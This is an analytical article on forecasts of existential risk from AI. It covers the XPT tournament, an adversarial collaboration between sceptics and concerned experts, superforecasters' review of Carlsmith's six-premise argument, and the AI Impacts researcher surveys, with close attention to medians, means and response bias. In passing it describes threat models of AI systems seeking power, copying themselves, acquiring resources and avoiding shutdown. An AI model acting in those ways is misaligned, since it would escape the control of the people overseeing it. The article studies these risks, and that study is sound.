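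Experts also dropped out of the tournament far more often than superforecasters, at rates of 51% and 19%, according to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement who cited the full report. The commenter speculates that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which could also make them more receptive to arguments about extinction, but offers no personality data. One participant thought dropout had contributed to the lack of agreement but considered other reasons stronger.

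Dropout also makes the failure to persuade harder to interpret. The catastrophe figures come from 30 of the 32 AI experts. Unless AI experts were much more likely to stay than the other experts, those 30 include people who left early and never heard the later arguments. The lack of movement would then be partly due to experts leaving rather than refusing to change their minds.

### What a median of 30 people can show

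Hadshar's figures show how a group's median can change when its membership does. Only some participants answered a follow-up survey after the tournament, so for a fair comparison the institute recalculated the tournament medians for those people alone, using the forecasts of 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts. The median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.38% to 0.225% for superforecasters and from 3% to 2% for AI experts, although nobody had revised a forecast. Leaving out ten superforecasters cut their group's median by about 40%.

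The choice of summary statistic matters even more for very low probabilities. For AI extinction by 2030, at least one superforecaster gave exactly 0% at every stage, while the highest answer at the first stage was 21.9%. Averaged over 88 people, that one high answer would alone bring the mean to about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the group's final median of one in a million. A single 0% would make the geometric mean of odds zero. Some zeros may be the result of rounding, but a literal 0% would mean certainty, which no forecaster can have.

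The institute focuses on medians, which are the safest figures to compare with later ones. But the medians don't show that at least one superforecaster put the chance of extinction within eight years above one in five.

Finally, participants may have found it hard to estimate such small probabilities. In the experiment described earlier, members of the public gave vastly lower extinction estimates when they answered in the form "1 in X". An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to reasoning about probability. A critic replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller in this group and still change the results completely. Neither could cite a test of the effect on experts or superforecasters.

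The reading material may also have influenced participants' estimates. For the AI question, the organisers supplied seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. If participants moved towards that figure, sceptics would have raised their estimates of extinction and the most worried would have lowered theirs, so the two groups may have disagreed more than their forecasts suggested.

The release of ChatGPT soon after the tournament raised the question of whether participants would still give the same answers. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 appeared, the institute asked a few of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mostly did not want to change their forecasts. With so few people, this is weak evidence about the other participants, but it does not suggest that ChatGPT had quickly brought the two sides together.

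## Attempts to bring experts and superforecasters together in 2023

Several readers of the XPT results suspected that participants disagreed because they had not talked enough. In April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with far fewer people and gave each of them much more time. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

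### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose the 22 participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* for their opposing views. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who, in the XPT, had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had argued their case well. The "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended many of them, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Because of this selection, the gap between the groups is not an estimate of how far apart experts and superforecasters were in general.

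The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

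The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
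|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 170. The means show less sign of convergence because the sceptics' mean fell while their median rose. At the end, the concerned group's mean was still more than 50 times the sceptics' mean.

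Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they were responding to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. One of these three went from 25% to 20%, the same change as in the group's median, because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. Another participant cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which could have come from the discussions. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group of people who followed the news that spring without joining the debates, so it is unclear how much the debates contributed to this small convergence.

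Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the matching lists and the long hours participants spent as evidence that poor engagement was not the cause. They call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because people can summarise an argument without having thought through its implications, and the concerned group had spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics.

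The organisers hand-picked the 22 participants and placed them in opposing camps beforehand. The result shows that weeks of serious discussion can fail to bring the sides together, but not how often it would fail among people with less extreme views or people not already divided this way. Each group had 11 people, so its median is one person's answer.

### How the study scored a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. The organisers wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, so that people would not have to wait until 2100 to learn something. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions meant to take ten minutes each to forecast, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four other, more detailed questions, one of which ran to 2070.

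For each question, participants gave the probability that the crux event $C$ would happen, and their probability of an existential catastrophe $U$ if it did. The organisers could then calculate what each person ought to believe if it did not happen:

$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}$$

Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, gives the crux event a 35% chance, and would raise their estimate to 28% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, their estimate has to fall to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average to their current 20%.

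The study scored cruxes in two ways. *Value of information* measures how much one person expects their forecast to change once they learn the answer. *Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they both know it. A question can score well on the first and badly on the second, for instance if the answer would make a worried person much more worried and leave a sceptic's forecast unchanged.

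A nearly perfect crux is possible in principle. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI produces explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. By 2030 they would know whether the growth had happened, and almost all of their disagreement would be gone.

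None of the real questions came close. The best one concerned METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? Across its two versions, this was the most helpful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The worked example uses the pair with the median score, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

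| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if METR finds it | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

To weight the two outcomes, the organisers combined Yael's and Blake's chances of the finding using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

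$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7 \text{ points}$$

The best short-term crux would therefore close about one point of a gap of more than twenty. (The published figure is 21.48 points, a narrowing of 5.35%. The percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, and the organisers seem to have applied it to the gap in points, which explains the small difference.)

If METR did find these abilities, Yael and Blake would disagree more, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would barely react. All the expected narrowing comes from the other outcome, in which years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes slightly less worried. Blake is less responsive than most sceptics, though. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR made the finding, but put the chance of that finding at only 1%.

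Small expected changes are partly unavoidable for people with very low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because that alone would imply a risk above 0.1% today. A low score on these cruxes therefore doesn't show that the sceptics were closed-minded.

Each group's most informative question before 2030 was about people like themselves. The sceptics' question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more by then, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would have halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. The median sceptic would not react to the researchers' change, so the second question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups, by about 10% for the median pair. Rosenberg and colleagues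 think participants treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible for each person, but a future shift in superforecasters' estimates could then be partly due to superforecasters following one another.

All these scores assume that people know how they would react to events, which there is reason to doubt. One question asked about two separate incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on their forecasts, their median risk estimate after such incidents was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more detailed version of the question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate if the incidents never happened. Concerned participants also often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet a few changed their estimates a lot during the project because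 policymakers were paying attention to AI.

### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer time. The set included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The median forecasts were:

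| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of severe harm at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. (The sceptics' medians for the separate periods add up to about 40%, but medians need not sum to the total.) So the sceptics also thought AI could do severe harm. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

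Much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics thought the last few per cent of tasks could take a very long time, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

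The size of the disagreement also depends on the severity of the outcome. The concerned group's estimate for the wider set of harms before 2100 is less than five times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. In percentage points, however, the gap is larger for the wider set of harms, at 27 compared with 20. Even for an event that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so the groups disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

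The groups also agree less about the next thousand years than their similar totals suggest, since one person may be thinking mainly of extinction and another of widespread misery. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people just followed the advice of AI systems that served them well. Participants who answered that question differently could give dates centuries apart while expecting much the same future.

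A concerned participant noted that sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. With four independent conditions, each 50% likely, the first method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives 94%. Arguments about AI alone are unlikely to settle which list to start from.

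### Good Judgment and Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, had written a report on the risk from AI systems that have advanced abilities, can make plans, and understand their situation well enough to act strategically. He broke his case for concern into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy arranged a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the report and make their own estimates.

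In the first round, 21 superforecasters worked alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they and other superforecasters could work as a team and challenge one another. In May 2023, it reopened the questions for a last round of updates.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
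|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
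| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six together | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three premises and much less confident in the last three. They expected people to build dangerous systems, but expected someone to stop the damage before it became permanent. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration held a similar view.

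Whether the superforecasters became more worried between the rounds depends on which figures one uses. Their median estimate for all six premises together rose from 0.3% to 1%, but the product of their six separate medians fell from 0.9% in September 2022 to 0.2% in May 2023. These measures can differ because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products, and because some forecasters gave totals far from the product of their own answers. One gave six answers that multiply to 0.4% and a total of 15%, perhaps because they suspected that multiplying many steps understates the risk.

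The rise to 1% has several possible causes, since forecasters had talked to each other, new ones had joined, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime. Knowledge of AI does not seem to have made the reviewers more worried at the start. The ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a median total of 0.15% in the first round, compared with 0.35% among the eight others who gave a single number. Carlsmith moved a little towards the superforecasters' view after reading their reviews.

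Good Judgment also asked a shorter set of questions. In May 2023, the superforecasters' median was a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. If that happened, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, which is more than twice their estimate for Carlsmith's six premises but covers 130 more years.

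## The autumn 2023 researcher survey, the first after ChatGPT

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers again, almost 11 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and seven months after it released GPT-4. Most of the questions were the same as in the summer 2022 survey, so comparing the two surveys gives the most direct evidence of whether researchers' estimates changed after those releases.

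Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers first offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen people and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 to take the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

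Every respondent received the value question and, near the end of the survey, one of three randomly chosen versions of the disempowerment question. About half got the "future AI advances" wording and a quarter got the "inability to control" wording. The remaining quarter got a new version, which added "within the next 100 years" to the "future AI advances" wording.

### The same medians, but one lower mean

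| Question | Answers, 2022 → 2023 | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value question, "extremely bad" | 559 → 2,704 | 5% → 5% | 14% → 9% | 48% → 38% |
| Future AI advances | 149 → 1,321 | 5% → 5% | 15.7% → 16.2% | 41–50% in 2023 |
| Inability to control AI | 162 → 661 | 10% → 10% | 20.5% → 19.4% | 51% in 2023 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 in 2023 only | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% in 2023 |

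(Grace and colleagues give the tail shares for the three disempowerment wordings as a range, from 41.2% to 51.4%. The top figure must belong to the "inability to control" wording, because a median of 10% means that at least half the answers were 10% or more.)

For the two repeated disempowerment wordings, the medians did not change and the means changed by about a point or less. The middle half of the answers also spanned the same width in both years, 19 points for "future AI advances" and 29 for "inability to control". On the value question, the median was also unchanged, but the mean fell by more than a third and the tail share fell by ten points. A reader could therefore conclude from the mean that researchers had become less worried after ChatGPT, or from the median that nothing had changed.

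Chance is unlikely to explain the lower mean. If answers to the value question varied as widely as answers to the disempowerment question, random sampling would typically shift the difference between the two years by about one point, but the actual difference is five. The slight move away from both extremes that Grace and colleagues describe was nearly all at the bad end, as the mean for "extremely good" only fell from 24% to 23%. By the scoring method Zhang and colleagues used for the 2019 survey, the average outlook improved from about 0.3 to about 0.4, still below the 0.52 of 2016.

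Answers to a separate question also suggest that fewer people were very worried. The share of respondents who said Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals points to one of the most important problems in the field fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023. But support for giving AI safety research a higher priority held steady, at 69% and then 70%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, but only the answers about when AI would reach various milestones, so his work neither supports nor undermines the fall in the mean risk estimate. It does help explain why means and medians can differ so much. On many of the timing questions, most respondents gave low probabilities for the nearer years while a minority gave very high ones, which pulled the mean well above the median. Adamczewski used the median for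 his preferred charts, though he rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low". He was much more confident that analysts should show how much individual answers vary.

Answers to the disempowerment question varied widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the "future AI advances" wording ran from 0% to 70%, so about one respondent in twenty gave 70% or more. On the value question, only one in ten gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 25% chance.

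The whole sample's mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, but the mean for disempowerment from "future AI advances" was 16.2%, even though the value question assumes that HLMI will exist and the disempowerment question does not. The gap is odd, because random halves and quarters of the same sample answered the disempowerment questions. Some respondents may expect weaker AI to cause the disaster, or may not regard every form of disempowerment as extremely bad. The format probably matters too, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and could give the worst a high figure only by taking probability from the other four. In 2022 the two means were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%. The wider gap in 2023 weakens AI Impacts' view that "extremely bad" mostly meant extinction or something close to it.

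### Who received an invitation

AAAI and IJCAI, two of the four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023, cover a wider range of AI topics. If researchers who published there were less worried than those at NeurIPS and ICML, adding them would have lowered the 2023 mean without anyone changing their mind. If they were more worried, adding them would have made the mean fall by less than it otherwise would have.

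In the comparisons Grace and colleagues made, researchers from the two original conferences answered much like the full sample, so the new venues are unlikely to explain a large change. But the 2023 paper does not give the two groups' means, so readers cannot tell how much of the five-point fall remains among researchers from the original conferences.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, raised a different objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She pointed out that AI Impacts still left out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Including them might have raised or lowered the estimates, but AI Impacts left them out in both years, so their absence cannot easily explain a change.

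### Who replied

The survey had a response rate of 15%, so the views of most invited researchers are unknown. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Their rate was therefore fairly normal for a survey of its size, but that doesn't guarantee a representative sample.

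Their comparison of respondents with non-respondents is more informative. They looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, and then checked whether the under-represented groups held different views:

| Group | Likelihood of replying, relative to average | Views of those who replied | Likely effect on the risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | Same median as academics on disempowerment | Little |
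| Women | 66% | Fewer extreme expectations, good or bad | Slightly too high |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% | Nearly the same as everyone else | Little |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% on disempowerment among those who studied there, against 5% in Europe and North America | Slightly too low |

Mitchell, who had ignored her invitation, suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to respond. The citation figures support her suspicion, but seniority made little difference to the answers. AI Impacts reports that 57.8% of all respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations. Time in the field made somewhat more difference, with the share falling to 48% among people who had worked in their current field for 20 years or longer.

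None of these biases looks large, and they don't all point the same way. However, the comparison only covers traits that the organisers could look up, which did not include non-respondents' views on extinction.

### Whether worried people were keener to answer

The most serious dispute is over whether people's views on AI risk affected who answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, objecting that the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. If sceptics tend to decline and safety researchers are eager to take part, both raise the estimates.

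Katja Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably over-represented. A handful had written to make sure that colleagues with similar interests had received invitations. But she doubts that this had much effect on the median. Her AI Impacts FAQ gives several reasons:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".
- About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.
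- Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the risk questions.
- Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough ceiling on the share of safety specialists.
- People who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% on the disempowerment question, the same as the whole sample.

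The last point is the strongest, since someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to take a survey because of it. Grace also considers a worst case in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the disempowerment question was among the least worried. The corrected median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

These replies are convincing for the median but less so for the mean. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 10.3% of respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject put the risk at 50% on average and were twice as likely as others to reply. Correcting for this would cut the mean for "future AI advances" from 16.2% to about 14.4%, while the median would probably stay at 5%. In the actual survey, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median for disempowerment (9%) than those who had thought little (5%).

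(The appendix to the 2023 paper also contains a much more dramatic figure, that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance. This can't be right if the next table in the appendix is correct, because that table gives the same group a median of 5%.)

Selective answering affects the comparison with 2022 only if it changed between the two surveys. It may have changed, because by October 2023 the earlier survey was well known and extinction from AI had become a public controversy. If this made worried researchers more likely to respond or sceptics less likely, the 2023 estimates would be too high relative to 2022 and would understate any fall in concern. If it instead led more sceptics to respond to register their disagreement, the estimates would be too low. The comparison with non-respondents covers only 2023, so it can't show which happened.

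Every survey of this kind may also be biased in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That optimism could lower their estimates of harm, though people who expect AI to become very powerful may also see more danger in it.

Some critics suspect that the survey's design is biased because AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find and that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias. The main risk questions were the same in both years, whatever influence the funders had on the choice of questions.

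### Question order and missing answers

AI Impacts changed the order of the questions. Before the value question, half of the 2023 respondents rated their concern about 11 possible harms from AI, such as false information, worsening inequality and authoritarian control. Thinking about these harms might have led people to imagine bad futures short of extinction and move probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". The median for "on balance bad" rose from 10% to 15%. But the list could equally have made people more worried about everything.

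Half the respondents, chosen at random, saw the list first, so comparing them with the other half would show how the list affected answers to the value question. Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison, so question order is a plausible reason for some of the fall in the mean.

Missing answers are another possible reason for the fall. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 participants, about three-quarters, answered the value question. In 2023, the survey software required an answer before people could continue, and 97% of participants gave one. If the people with no recorded answer in 2022 were less worried than the rest, that year's 14% mean was too high. But even if all 179 of them had given "extremely bad" a probability of zero, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023. Missing answers could therefore account for much of the fall, but not all of it.

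### Wording and small groups

Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* criticizes the disempowerment question for being vague and having no time limit. A new version of the question with a 100-year limit partly addresses this. Its median was 5%, the same as for the version without a limit, and its mean of 14.4% was only 1.8 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents were either already thinking mostly about the next century or paying little attention to the limit.

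Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI would exist. His objection applies to the value question but not to the disempowerment question. The 2022 survey included the same assumption, so the objection concerns the size of the estimates more than the change in them.

Combining answers to the three disempowerment wordings can still create a false change between surveys. About half of the 2022 respondents were asked the "inability to control" version, which gets higher answers, but only a quarter of the 2023 respondents were. Averaging all the answers within each year gives 18.2% for 2022 and 16.6% for 2023, but most of this apparent drop in concern comes from the change in which questions people were asked.

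Asking a different question can also make researchers seem almost unconcerned. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers said an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence worried them most. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, because a researcher who gives disaster that probability can still worry more about misinformation, which 86% of the AI Impacts respondents said deserved substantial or extreme concern.

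The 2022 disempowerment figures come from small groups. AI Impacts chose these groups at random, so their size makes the figures imprecise but does not bias them. A standard calculation from the published spreads puts the true change in the mean for "future AI advances" somewhere between a fall of three points and a rise of four. For "inability to control", the range runs from a fall of between five and six points to a rise of three. Together, these results make a five-point fall like the one on the value question unlikely, so the difference between the two types of question is probably real.

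### How much an unchanged median can hide

Many researchers answer 5%, so the median doesn't change easily. On the value question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median would have changed only if roughly another 8% of respondents had answered below 5% or another 12% had answered 10% or more.

In 2022, far fewer answers would have had to change to raise the median. Since 48% of respondents gave 10% or more, only a few more such answers would have made the median 10%. It would then have halved between the two surveys, and journalists could have reported that researchers became much calmer after ChatGPT, even though the answers themselves would have been almost the same.

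The unchanged medians are evidence against a large rise in concern among typical researchers. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced most of them that disaster was a serious prospect, the median for "future AI advances" would have risen well above 5%, and the mean would probably have risen by more than half a percentage point. The 2023 survey also found the same median for that question as the 2022 survey, with nearly nine times as many answers, so the earlier 5% is unlikely to have been a fluke of a small sample.

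But researchers may have changed their minds for reasons that cancelled out. In the same survey, their combined forecast for when HLMI would have an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047, which could have made them more worried. Governments and the public were also paying far more attention to AI risk, which had led some of the concerned participants in that spring's adversarial collaboration to lower their estimates. AI Impacts did not ask respondents why they chose their figures and published no comparison of the same people's answers in 2022 and 2023.

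## The December 2024 researcher survey and the choice of summary statistic

In December 2024, about three months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers for a fourth time. The median answer to the main disempowerment question rose to 10%, from 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and the share of researchers who answered 10% or more probably rose by three to seven points. The median doubled because this fairly small increase brought that share to at least half.

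### Matching the wording

AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the AI Impacts website, calls the survey the largest of its kind at the time, a description that better fits the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives a detailed account. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at the six venues used for the previous survey. It received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

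A Czech technology site, in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports a mean of 18% and a median of 10% from 1,489 answers. These answers cannot all be to one wording, because AI Impacts splits its respondents at random among three wordings and 1,489 is 94% of the whole sample. Portfolio confirms that the figure combines all three, and also gives separate results for the "future AI advances" wording. That allows a comparison with the same wording in 2023:

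| Disempowerment question | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", median | 5% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances", mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| All three wordings, median | 5% | 10% |
| All three wordings, mean | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| All three wordings, share answering 10% or more | 44–48% | 51% |

The 2023 range in the last row is an estimate from the lowest and highest shares for the separate wordings, weighted by the number of answers to each.

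The 2022 survey does not belong in the combined rows because it used a different mix of question wordings. Its combined mean was 18.2%, the same as in 2024, so including it would make concern seem to dip in 2023 and then fully recover. For the "future AI advances" wording alone, the mean rose from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024.

### How five people in a hundred can double a median

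Suppose 100 researchers answer in round numbers. Ten say 0%, 20 say 1%, 23 say 5%, 21 say 10%, 11 say 25%, ten say 50% and five say 90%. The median is 5%, because 53 answer 5% or less. The table shows how the group's figures would change after three different changes of opinion, each starting from the original answers.

| Change | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more | Share at 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
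| None | 5% | 15.7% | 47% | 26% |
| Five people go from 5% to 10% | 10% | 16.0% | 52% | 26% |
| Ten people go from 10% to 50% | 5% | 19.7% | 47% | 36% |
| All 30 people at 0% or 1% go to 5% | 5% | 17.0% | 47% | 26% |

The first of these changes is the smallest, but it is the only one that moves the median. The five people may hardly have changed their minds, since someone who thinks the risk is "maybe 7%" could answer 5% one year and 10% the next.

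If ten people raise their estimate to 50%, opinion has shifted much more, but the median stays at 5%. The share answering 10% or more doesn't change either, because those ten people were already in it. In the last row, everyone who had dismissed the risk starts to take it seriously, yet the median and both tail shares stay the same. A tail share would show this change only with a lower threshold, such as 5% or more, where the share would rise from 70% to 100%. The mean rises in all three cases, but on its own it cannot show whether sceptics or worried people changed their answers.

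Statisticians have a way to reduce the jump in the median, which is to treat each round answer as standing for a range. Here, 5% could stand for anything from 3% to 7.5%, halfway to the answers on either side, and 10% for anything from 7.5% to 17.5%. The median is then

$$m = L + \frac{n/2 - F}{f}\,w$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents, $L$ is the bottom of the range that contains the middle respondent, $w$ is the width of that range, $f$ is the number of people in it and $F$ is the number of people below it. For the original 100 answers, this gives

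$$3 + \frac{50-30}{23} \times 4.5 \approx 6.9\%$$

After five people move from 5% to 10%, it gives

$$7.5 + \frac{50-48}{26} \times 10 \approx 8.3\%$$

The ordinary median doubles, while the smoothed one rises by about a fifth.

A rough version of this calculation is possible for the real surveys. In 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more, which puts the smoothed median just under 8%. For 2023, the calculation also requires the share of answers from 5% up to just below 10%, which was 20% on that year's value question. If that share was similar on the disempowerment question, the smoothed median was between 6% and 7%.

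### Whether the doubling survives

The median doubled on a question whose wording had not changed, but that does not mean researchers had become twice as worried.

Even the doubling of the median could be partly due to chance. With 1,489 answers, chance alone can easily move a share near 50% by two and a half points in either direction, so the true share answering 10% or more could have been anywhere from about 48.5% to 53.5%. If AI Impacts had drawn another sample from the same population, just under half might have answered 10% or more, and the median would have been 5% again.

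The evidence for some increase is better, though still not strong. If answers varied as widely as in 2023 and about half the respondents again saw the "future AI advances" wording, the true rise in the mean for that wording was somewhere between zero and four points. The change in the share of respondents answering 10% or more has a margin of error of about three points each way, so a rise of three points could be chance, but a rise of seven probably would not be.

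A change in who answered is a more serious alternative explanation. The venues were the same as in 2023, so that difference no longer complicates the comparison. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and a small difference in people's willingness to reply could matter. Suppose that 46% of the invited researchers would have answered 10% or more, about the same as in 2023. If 11% of those people replied and only 9% of the others did, the share among respondents would be 51%, and the median would double without anyone becoming more worried.

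There is no direct evidence that this happened. In 2024, AI Impacts added a link through which people who declined could explain why, and only 12 used it. Two of the 12 cited, among other reasons, concerns that such research would encourage calls to slow AI down, or draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' FAQ, points out that "no time" can also conceal an opinion, since someone more concerned about AI might have found the time. Twelve replies are too few to measure any of this, and there is no matching figure for 2023.

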